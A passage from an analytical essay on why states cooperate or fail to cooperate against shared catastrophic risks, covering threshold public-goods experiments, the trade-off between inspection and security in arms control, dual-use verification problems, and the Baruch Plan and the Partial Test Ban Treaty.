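| 150 exactly | Depends on whether it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
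| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed abruptly at about the predicted place. With a range of 145–155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. With a range of 140–160, every group suffered the catastrophe. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they probably describe the same groups, so they should not count as a second confirmation.)

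The formula implies that a larger loss makes more uncertainty tolerable, but the experiment could not test this for threats to survival. If *X* were €95 instead of €15, the limit would rise from 15.8 to 100, and players would have a selfish reason to contribute all 200 chips even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Countries might therefore cooperate to avoid a danger they regard as the end of everything, even if they are very unsure where it begins. But this works only if they know of some level of restraint that is definitely safe. Barrett finds that if the probability tails off gradually, with no sharp upper limit, coordination normally collapses.

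Countries are also likely to act for years before learning where a threshold lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) simulated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* by giving some groups new information halfway through a version of Milinski's ten-round game. Of their 240 participants in Australia, 60 knew from the start that the threshold was $120, and the other 180 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no effect. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased contributions. Groups that received this warning were more than twice as likely to avoid catastrophe as groups that faced the full range throughout, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

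That warning gave players a more precise location for the danger but left its expected position unchanged. A warning can also show that the danger is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026). Their 750 participants played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the game. Each player began with 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. The table shows how many groups reached 100 or 150 tokens, the midpoints of the possible ranges.

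| What players knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exactly | 100% | |
| 50–150 | 80% | |
| 150 exactly | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 135–165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

(The 90 per cent cannot be exact, because no whole number of groups out of 25 gives that figure. The significance test in the paper fits 24 groups, or 96 per cent.)

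Both warnings made players contribute much more in the second half, but hardly helped them to reach 150. The difference between 28 and 36 per cent could easily be due to chance. This was partly because even a precise warning that people respond to may come too late. Five players contributing 4 tokens each per round can add at most 100 in five rounds. A group that had contributed 60 by halfway, about what the theory predicts for cooperative players facing the original range, needed 90 of those 100 to reach 150.

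The 64 per cent is perhaps more surprising, because those groups knew the exact threshold from the start. To reach 150, each player had to give up 30 tokens on average and would end with 10, compared with an expected 4 if nobody paid. With a threshold of 100, each would end with 20. If the game is treated as a single decision, as with the 35 per cent above, paying is worthwhile when a player puts the chance that the others will pay at one in nine or higher for a threshold of 100, but one in three or higher for 150. This may explain the difference between the two versions, but it cannot fully explain the result, since Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed about as much confidence and almost all their groups succeeded. The players in the 2026 study had to keep up large contributions for ten rounds. They were also more varied, as Hurlstone and colleagues recruited adults across the United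 Kingdom through an online platform, with an average age of about 40.

### Why enforcement is weakest where states need it most

These results suggest that when countries know the threshold and fear it enough, a treaty mainly has to settle who does what. Little enforcement is needed, and pledges were enough for the students. When the threshold is uncertain, each country is tempted to hold back. A believable penalty would be most valuable then, but it is also hard to sustain.

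When a country breaks a treaty, the usual penalty is that the injured parties stop complying too, which also hurts them. If the treaty protects everyone from a shared catastrophe, this penalty increases the danger to the countries that impose it. They would probably rather overlook the breach, and a government thinking of cheating can foresee this. Barrett counts a treaty as self-enforcing only if no country wants to join or leave and the members still want to do what it requires of them after another country has left.

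Few treaties pass this test without a threshold. Barrett's version of the model has 20 countries. Each unit cut benefits every country by *b* = 1, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. To slow gradual warming, the countries would together do best by cutting 400 units. Without a treaty, each would cut 1 unit, for a total of 20. A self-enforcing treaty attracts only three members, who cut 3 units each, so the total rises to 26. Barrett finds that an uncertain threshold makes little difference to this poor result, though it greatly strengthens the case for cooperating.

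Governments cannot solve this problem by declaring a threshold. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 they endorsed a limit of 2 degrees Celsius of warming, and within a year they were discussing 1.5. The Paris Agreement mentions both. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus that danger begins at 2 degrees. A country that expects nothing in particular to happen at 2.1 degrees has no special reason to stop at 2. Barrett and Dannenberg apply their model to an estimate that the great ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. In the model, countries may agree that 350 would be best, propose a higher target, pledge less than that target requires, do less than they pledged, and pass 550.

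Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than players facing no threshold. If warming also does gradual damage, that extra effort is worth having, though it may not be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need penalties that do not depend on fear of the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because players could only make non-binding announcements. The results show that pledges can be enough when people know the threshold, but fail badly when they do not. The experiments cannot show whether a binding agreement would have rescued the groups that failed. In the model, such an agreement would need a penalty that its members were willing to impose.

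### From paid students to governments

Participants in the 2026 experiment earned £18.73 on average, including a £6 show-up fee. Governments deal with larger sums and differ from one another in ways that most of these experiments deliberately left out.

States also differ in wealth. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students play Milinski's game with a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if the group missed its target. In half the groups, a computer made the first three rounds of contributions unequal, so that three "rich" players still had €40 and three "poor" ones had €28. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could announce their intended contributions, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. In successful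 groups, the rich contributed enough to make up for their head start, and they began early. They gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which players chose their own contributions, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

Communication seems to have overcome most of the handicap, though with ten groups of each kind the evidence is fairly weak. Everyone in these groups could also lose everything they had left, whereas climate change, as Tavoni and colleagues recognise, threatens some countries much more than others. This is harder to deal with. Suppose that nine players in the 2012 chip game would lose €15 and the tenth only €4. The tenth would rather hold back, because doing its share is worthwhile only if it has at least €5.25 at stake. The others could solve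 this by each offering it about 14 cents, or €1.25 in total, if the group reaches the threshold. Such payments can restore cooperation if the most threatened have the money and the least threatened believe they will pay. Kiribati could not afford to pay a large emitter to cooperate, but rich countries that fear the same threshold might be able to.

The small number of large emitters may also help. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if the world cannot stay below a threshold without countries such as China and the United States, each has a selfish reason to act when it is confident that enough others will. The article acknowledges that uncertainty about the threshold can remove this incentive.

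Disbelief is another obstacle to cooperation. The students might not have known how large the loss would be, but they all knew the odds and had no reason to doubt them, whereas governments can disagree about whether the danger exists at all. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* notes that the original collective-risk game also had versions in which failure carried only a 50 or 10 per cent chance of loss. A player who pays nothing then expects to keep €20 or €36 of the original €40, while one who cooperates fully keeps €20. At 10 per cent, gambling is the better choice for anyone who cares only about the average outcome. A government that thinks the danger is remote faces much the same choice.

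The higher the stakes, the less certain a state needs to be that a threat is real before it cooperates. In the chip game, a player who is sure that the others will contribute should also contribute if the chance that the loss is real is at least 35 per cent. If the possible loss were €525 instead of €15, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. A government could therefore accept restraint to avert a threat to its existence even if it thinks the threat is probably imaginary. However, it may have other reasons to express doubt, since other governments may then do more of the work. In the experiment behind *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results by helping willing players to persist, but had no effect on committed free riders. The article suggests that climate negotiators may get further by building on existing goodwill than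 by persuading sceptics.

Governments also act for other people, who can remove them. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, compared groups of six people playing for themselves with groups of six representatives, each playing for a "country" of three. Each group played three games, and the countries could replace their representatives between games. In the first game, 60 per cent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target but only 33 per cent of the representatives' groups did, even though the researchers had picked the first representatives at random. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less.

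Selfish representatives gave less than their share, but often still gave enough for the others to save the group by giving more. With experience, the others increasingly did so. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish representatives' behaviour extortion, because the fair players could refuse to be exploited only by risking their own money. Across all versions of the experiment, including one with 18 people playing for themselves, the success rate rose from 40 per cent in the first game to 67 per cent in the third. This improvement partly answers the worry about governments, but it is less reassuring if the catastrophe is irreversible, since states would then have to succeed the first time.

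For rival powers, the most serious omission from Barrett's model is probably the prize for defecting. A country that cheats in the model only saves the cost of its contribution, but in a contest over a weapon or a technology it may also gain power over the others. If this gain is worth *G* and the defector keeps it even if the catastrophe happens, a player in the chip game with a known threshold will do its share only if *X* is at least €5.25 + *G*. With *X* at €15, any *G* above €9.75 turns the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

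If crossing a known threshold would certainly kill everyone, the prize, *G*, is worth nothing, and fear encourages cooperation even more than it did in the experiment. But a government may expect to survive a catastrophe that ruins its rivals. Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the prize much more tempting, because each further step brings some of the advantage for certain and adds only a little to the risk. If a player in the 2014 game gained an extra €1.00 for every chip withheld, the tolerable range of uncertainty would shrink from 15.8 to about 7.7 (15/1.95). The 145–155 range, in which some groups made themselves safe, would then be too wide.

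A state that wrongly trusts its rivals also loses more in a race. In the original chip game, a player who contributed while everyone else held back wasted €5.25. Suppose that the player also loses €15 by falling behind the others, but that nobody gains by defecting from a group that is otherwise cooperating. Mutual restraint is still stable and the best outcome for everyone, but contributing now makes sense only if a player thinks the chance that the others will contribute is at least 20.25/30, or about 68 per cent, up from 35 per cent. A rival's pledge may not give a government that much confidence, and a government that can check what the rival is doing has less need to rely on the pledge.

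## Why rivals who fear each other rarely accept inspection

States seldom let a rival see everything they are building, and they seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspection can make a state easier to attack. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns things about the base that would help to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack with what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

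### The conditions for a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* models a dispute between two states, A and B. Only B can build a new weapon and only A monitors, though the paper's appendix shows that similar results hold when both can arm and inspect. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. Without inspectors, A has only its own spies and satellites. Inspections make A more likely to notice secret arming, but they also mean A would do better in a war.

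A deal with inspectors requires two conditions. The simplified version here ignores the discounting of later rounds and assumes that the inspectors' information would harm B in a war as much as it helps A. The chance that one secret attempt gives B the weapon is *p*, and the attempt costs *k*. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *m*. *L* is the joint loss the two states avoid by making a deal instead of fighting. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than in a war without it. Complete openness would improve A's prospects in a war by *a*, and partial openness by *am*.

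B has no reason to cheat if

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*) × *L* ≥ *p*(*G* + *am*) − *k*

A has no reason to attack if

*am* ≤ *L* − (*pG* − *k*)

The left side of the first condition is the chance that A finds out, multiplied by the most B can lose when the deal collapses. A can find out either because the weapon appears or because monitoring catches the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from trying. In the second condition, the deal must give B at least *pG* − *k*, because B could get that much by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The rest of *L* must be worth at least as much to A as an attack that uses the inspectors' information.

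The first condition sets a minimum for *m* and the second sets a maximum. The table shows both limits for invented numbers, with *p* = 0.2, *k* = 2 and *L* = 10.

| Value of the weapon to B (*G*) | Value of exposed secrets to A (*a*) | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 33% | 60% | Yes |
| 35 | 10 | 50% | 50% | Only at exactly 50% |
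| 40 | 10 | 67% | 40% | No |
| 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% | No |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |

As B's weapon becomes more dangerous, A needs better detection, but B can safely allow less inspection. This is because B demands a larger share of what the deal saves, so A gets less and has less reason not to attack. A bigger threat from A has a similar effect. For example, if exposed secrets are worth 20 to A instead of 10, no level of inspection works, even when *G* is only 30.

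Coe and Vaynman find that two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspectors learn nothing useful except whether B is complying. Perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than having no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. So fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states don't agree to arms control. A must also be unable to promise believably that it won't exploit what it sees. In the model, B refuses inspectors to protect itself in a war, even when A already knows that B is arming, so a refusal is poor evidence that a state has something to hide.

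States don't need inspectors if their own spies and satellites already provide enough information to verify a rival's compliance. The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or easy to mistake for civilian goods, and for governments that keep other secrets in the same places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. A state could turn the material into bombs at any of its many military bases and pass the work off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to every base.

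### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. They chose these cases because the periods, weapons and states differ widely. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries, though this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

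The theory would be hard to defend if rivals signed and kept limits that neither could monitor, refused limits that both thought they could check safely, or admitted inspectors who they believed would expose serious weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman use documents to judge how severe the trade-off looked to policymakers at the time. Because they know how each negotiation ended, they may be too ready to find a severe trade-off wherever talks failed.

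Iraq is a stark example of how inspection can threaten a ruler's survival. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this with its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, some of which came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore wanted access to presidential palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams.

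Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This seems too confident, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and Washington might have kept trying to remove Saddam even after verifying that he had disarmed. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a ruler with no banned weapons can still have good reason to fear inspectors.

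Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear about any substantial cheating. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription produced a reserve of trained men and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers. Inspection would have been feasible, since the Allies had already supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain resisted extending inspection to other countries, including itself, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It worried that if France found out, the French would doubt Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany. This danger differs slightly from the one in the model, because Britain was worried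 about losing an ally's confidence as well as helping an enemy.

Governments tended to describe whatever weapons they relied on most as defensive, so the appendix finds little support for the idea that the powers simply limited offensive weapons and kept defensive ones.

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused inspection, and American officials privately did not want it either. SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. It limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves.

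The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, required inspectors because mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It backed away from that demand when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology in American factories, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

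The hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that could distinguish the two without opening the canisters.

Soviet secrets had not changed much, but politicians were now judging their importance. In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him. They had come to think that inspection would embarrass the army without much harming the country's security. The trade-off thus depends on what leaders believe about their secrets. This makes the theory harder to refute, because when a deal succeeds,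 one can usually find somebody who had decided that the risk was small.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the success of SALT I differently. The United States already had reconnaissance satellites when the freeze failed in 1964, but it could not tell military rockets from space launchers because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s, long-range missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Satellites improved at about the same time as missiles became more distinctive, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which change mattered more.

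Vaynman and Volpe classify a technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access will reveal unrelated weapons and trade secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Close inspection is risky, but states can often do without it (warships, aircraft) |
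| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspection is necessary but tolerable (nuclear material) | Inspection is necessary and reveals too much (drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. Nuclear material is easier to control, even though the same plant can produce fuel for power stations or bombs. A government that admits inspectors to its nuclear plants reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many states accepted International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections under the NPT. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but also recognised that inspection could reassure Moscow and so make an attack on Germany less likely.

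Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, which they counted as 29 episodes because some changed category over time. Space technology is a particularly useful case because it moved from the most favourable category for arms control to the least. In the 1960s, satellites did only a few things, and American intelligence could usually identify their purpose. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting spacecraft could expose too much sensitive information.

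The worsening of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan cannot fully explain this, because the talks had stalled earlier in 1979, the same year the two governments signed SALT II. The evidence for the most favourable category is thinner because only two of the 29 episodes fall into it.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for the theory because states signed it even though biotechnology was already in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because the parties had no adequate way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union did run an enormous secret biological weapons programme, as one might expect if a ban cannot be checked. But since states signed the treaty anyway, the trade-off better explains which agreements they can rely on than which ones they will sign.

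### Other reasons for the rarity of arms control

Perhaps governments do not want limits badly enough for inspection to matter. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing see little harm in having no agreement. Each hopes to get better terms by waiting, or to trade arms control for concessions elsewhere, such as in Ukraine. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that a state which wants to stay ahead should still prefer an agreement that preserves its lead and lets it spend less. That is true in a model where both sides know who would win, but real governments may disagree about this, and the one behind may expect to catch up. The Soviet Union also objected to the 1964 freeze because it would have left the Soviets with fewer weapons than the United States.

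The point at which talks break down helps distinguish between these explanations. Governments holding out for an advantage should quarrel over the limits or never start negotiating. If inspection is the obstacle, they should be able to agree on the limits but then get stuck on access. The INF talks followed the second pattern. Less than a month before the signing, the two sides had agreed on what to abolish but were still arguing about verification, including which American sites the Soviets could monitor. Weisiger's explanation fits better where serious talks have not begun.

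Internal records are much better evidence than governments' public statements. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. Far fewer internal records are available from the Soviet side.

Distrust is a weaker explanation, because monitoring is useful precisely when states do not trust each other. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states have signed agreements in both tense and friendly periods. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating the 1972 treaty on missile defences with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk.

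Domestic opposition delays agreements. Coe and Vaynman trace much of it back to the trade-off, since hawks object that monitoring is too weak to catch cheating. If inspection were harmless, a government could satisfy them by accepting as much of it as they wanted. This explains opponents who sincerely want better verification, but not those who would oppose any concession to an enemy. Weisiger expects many members of Congress to be in the second group.

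### Why political upheaval can help

Domestic politics can also make an agreement possible. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes foreign governments less sure of what a state will do next. It is enough that they are no longer certain it will cheat, even if they don't believe it has become friendlier.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30 under light monitoring, but only 6 if intrusive inspectors discover the cheating early. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat expects to lose 4.4 even with inspectors, so it refuses to sign. If political upheaval in the rival state lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, the state expects to gain 2 with inspectors, but would still expect to lose 10 under light monitoring. Vaynman calls this route to an agreement the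 "risking" pathway. In the "hedging" pathway, states that used to rely on informal restraint become less sure of each other and sign a written agreement to exchange modest amounts of information.

Vaynman supports the argument with statistics on the agreements and four case studies. The INF Treaty and the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel illustrate risking, and the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan illustrates hedging. The fourth case is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which followed the election of a new Iranian president.

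Uncertainty is hard to separate from real change in cases like these. Mikhail Gorbachev made Washington less sure of its old assumptions, but he also changed Soviet policy on inspection. The strongest evidence for Vaynman's theory would be cases in which a new leader turned out to be no different from the last and the agreement followed anyway.

### How states have made inspection safer

Negotiators can widen the range of possible deals by improving detection without exposing more secrets, or by exposing fewer secrets without weakening detection. Satellites improve detection without exposing more secrets because they photograph a rival's bases whether or not there is a treaty, so using the pictures to check compliance creates no new danger. They have become more important to Washington and Moscow since New START, their last binding arrangement for transparency about strategic nuclear weapons,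 expired in February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

Small commercial satellites may also help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) counts nearly 1,000 working satellites weighing 1 to 10 kilograms in April 2021, most of them owned by companies and universities. A government can publish commercial pictures of a violation without revealing what its spy satellites can do. If anyone can buy a picture of a base, its owner also has less reason to keep inspectors out to hide its location. But states that know what satellites can see are better at hiding things from them. In 1979, U.S. officials feared that the Soviet Union had learned enough about American reconnaissance satellites to weaken the monitoring of SALT II.

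States can also exchange data, for example by declaring how many weapons they have and where, so that the other side can compare the declaration with what it sees. This requires less access than a general search, but the other side could use a list of bases to choose targets. States can also cheat on the exchange. According to Egel and Vaynman, the Soviet Union encrypted missile test data that it was supposed to share under SALT II.

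Managed access means admitting inspectors but restricting where they go, when they visit and what they can measure. The 1953 Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the timing and location of inspections, and the INF Treaty ended them after a set period. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but no comparable access to military bases, where they might have collected targeting information for the United States.

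Restrictions reassure the host only if it can confirm that inspectors are following them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this "demonstrable control". A host can confiscate an inspector's notebook but cannot check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is safer, because both sides can agree on its resolution and direction. For nuclear warheads, researchers are working on "information barriers", which filter out design secrets, and on tests that confirm two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. The host must understand such a device before trusting it, but the inspecting state may not want to explain its best technology. An older, familiar instrument can therefore be more useful than a more advanced one. American experts had to explain the INF scanner to their Soviet counterparts, who later complained that its images were several centimetres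 larger than the treaty allowed.

A third party such as the IAEA can inspect on everybody's behalf and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides must then trust it to catch cheating and to keep each side's secrets from the other. Because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a threatened government has good reason to doubt that its secrets will be kept.

None of these methods helps when the information inspectors need to check is itself dangerous to reveal. Weisiger notes that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small. A state with ten mobile missiles may need to keep their locations secret from an enemy to survive, but an inspector who has just counted all ten knows where they are.

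## Whether crises lead to treaties

Governments that have resisted arms control for years sometimes sign a treaty soon after a narrow escape, but the timing alone does not prove that the escape led them to sign. A near-disaster could make a treaty more likely in at least four ways. It could convince governments that the danger is greater than they had thought. It could frighten the public, who then press officials who have not changed their minds. It could affect the particular leaders who lived through it. Or it could briefly weaken opponents of an agreement, such as generals and hostile legislators.

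If a scare leads to a treaty by weakening the treaty's opponents, the treaty has to come before they recover. If it works through its effect on leaders, that effect should fade when they leave office. If it works through public pressure, the public has to know about the scare, and the agreement should address whatever the public fears, which may not be what nearly went wrong.

| Scare | Proposed or actual agreement | Time from scare to signature | States bound | Left out |
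|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan for control of atomic energy | Never signed | None | Neither side gave up a main demand |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Three at first, about 100 more soon after, but never France or China | Underground tests |
| War scare, November 1983 | INF Treaty | 4 years | The United States and the Soviet Union | Missiles on ships and aircraft, warheads, other countries' missiles |
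| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted after more than 5 years, not yet open for signature | None so far | WHO power over national measures. Rules on sharing pathogens postponed |

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Hiroshima made governments consider ideas that they would have dismissed a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say this was mainly because the new weapon was spectacularly destructive and people felt that ordinary diplomacy had failed. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress liked him.

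In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement, so a great power caught building bombs could block its own punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in such cases. He argued that a state might have a bomb within a year of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

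American newspapers mostly liked the plan, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Critics in Washington also thought it was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others could act against it anyway, by going to war if necessary. Wallace's argument is persuasive for violations by a great power, because abolishing the veto would have made punishment easier to authorise without making the Soviet Union any easier to defeat.

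Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, set penalties in domestic law, and keep the veto. Each side asked the other to give up its main advantage first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then pulled out while it still had its bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar lesson from later work, that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

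The Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter the Soviet army and that their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed very dangerous to Moscow.

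Public pressure affected what governments said. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Molotov told Stalin in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but continued his bomb programme. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were also negotiating only for propaganda by mid-1946.

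Hiroshima made the bomb seem more dangerous but also more worth having. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, cooperation is worthwhile only if the loss from catastrophe exceeds the prize for defecting by at least €5.25. Suppose a scare raises the loss from €15 to €25 and the prize from €5 to €21. A player who trusts the others should cooperate before the scare, when the difference is €10, but not afterwards, when it is €4.

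The next shock had a similar effect. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States responded by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Cuba and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis ended with an informal settlement, but it prompted Kennedy and Khrushchev to return to formal arms control. In letters they exchanged on 28 October 1962, as the crisis ended, both mentioned disarmament, and Kennedy named a nuclear test ban as a priority. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

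Governments agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been discussing a test ban for about eight years. The public had worried about radioactive fallout since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain formally proposed a ban covering the same kinds of test as the eventual treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the crisis may help to explain why Moscow later changed its mind.

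The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left states free to test underground unless the explosion spread radioactive debris beyond their borders. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to check suspicious tremors on Soviet soil. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev refused to go higher. Unable to agree, they eventually dropped underground tests from the deal, which removed the need for inspectors.

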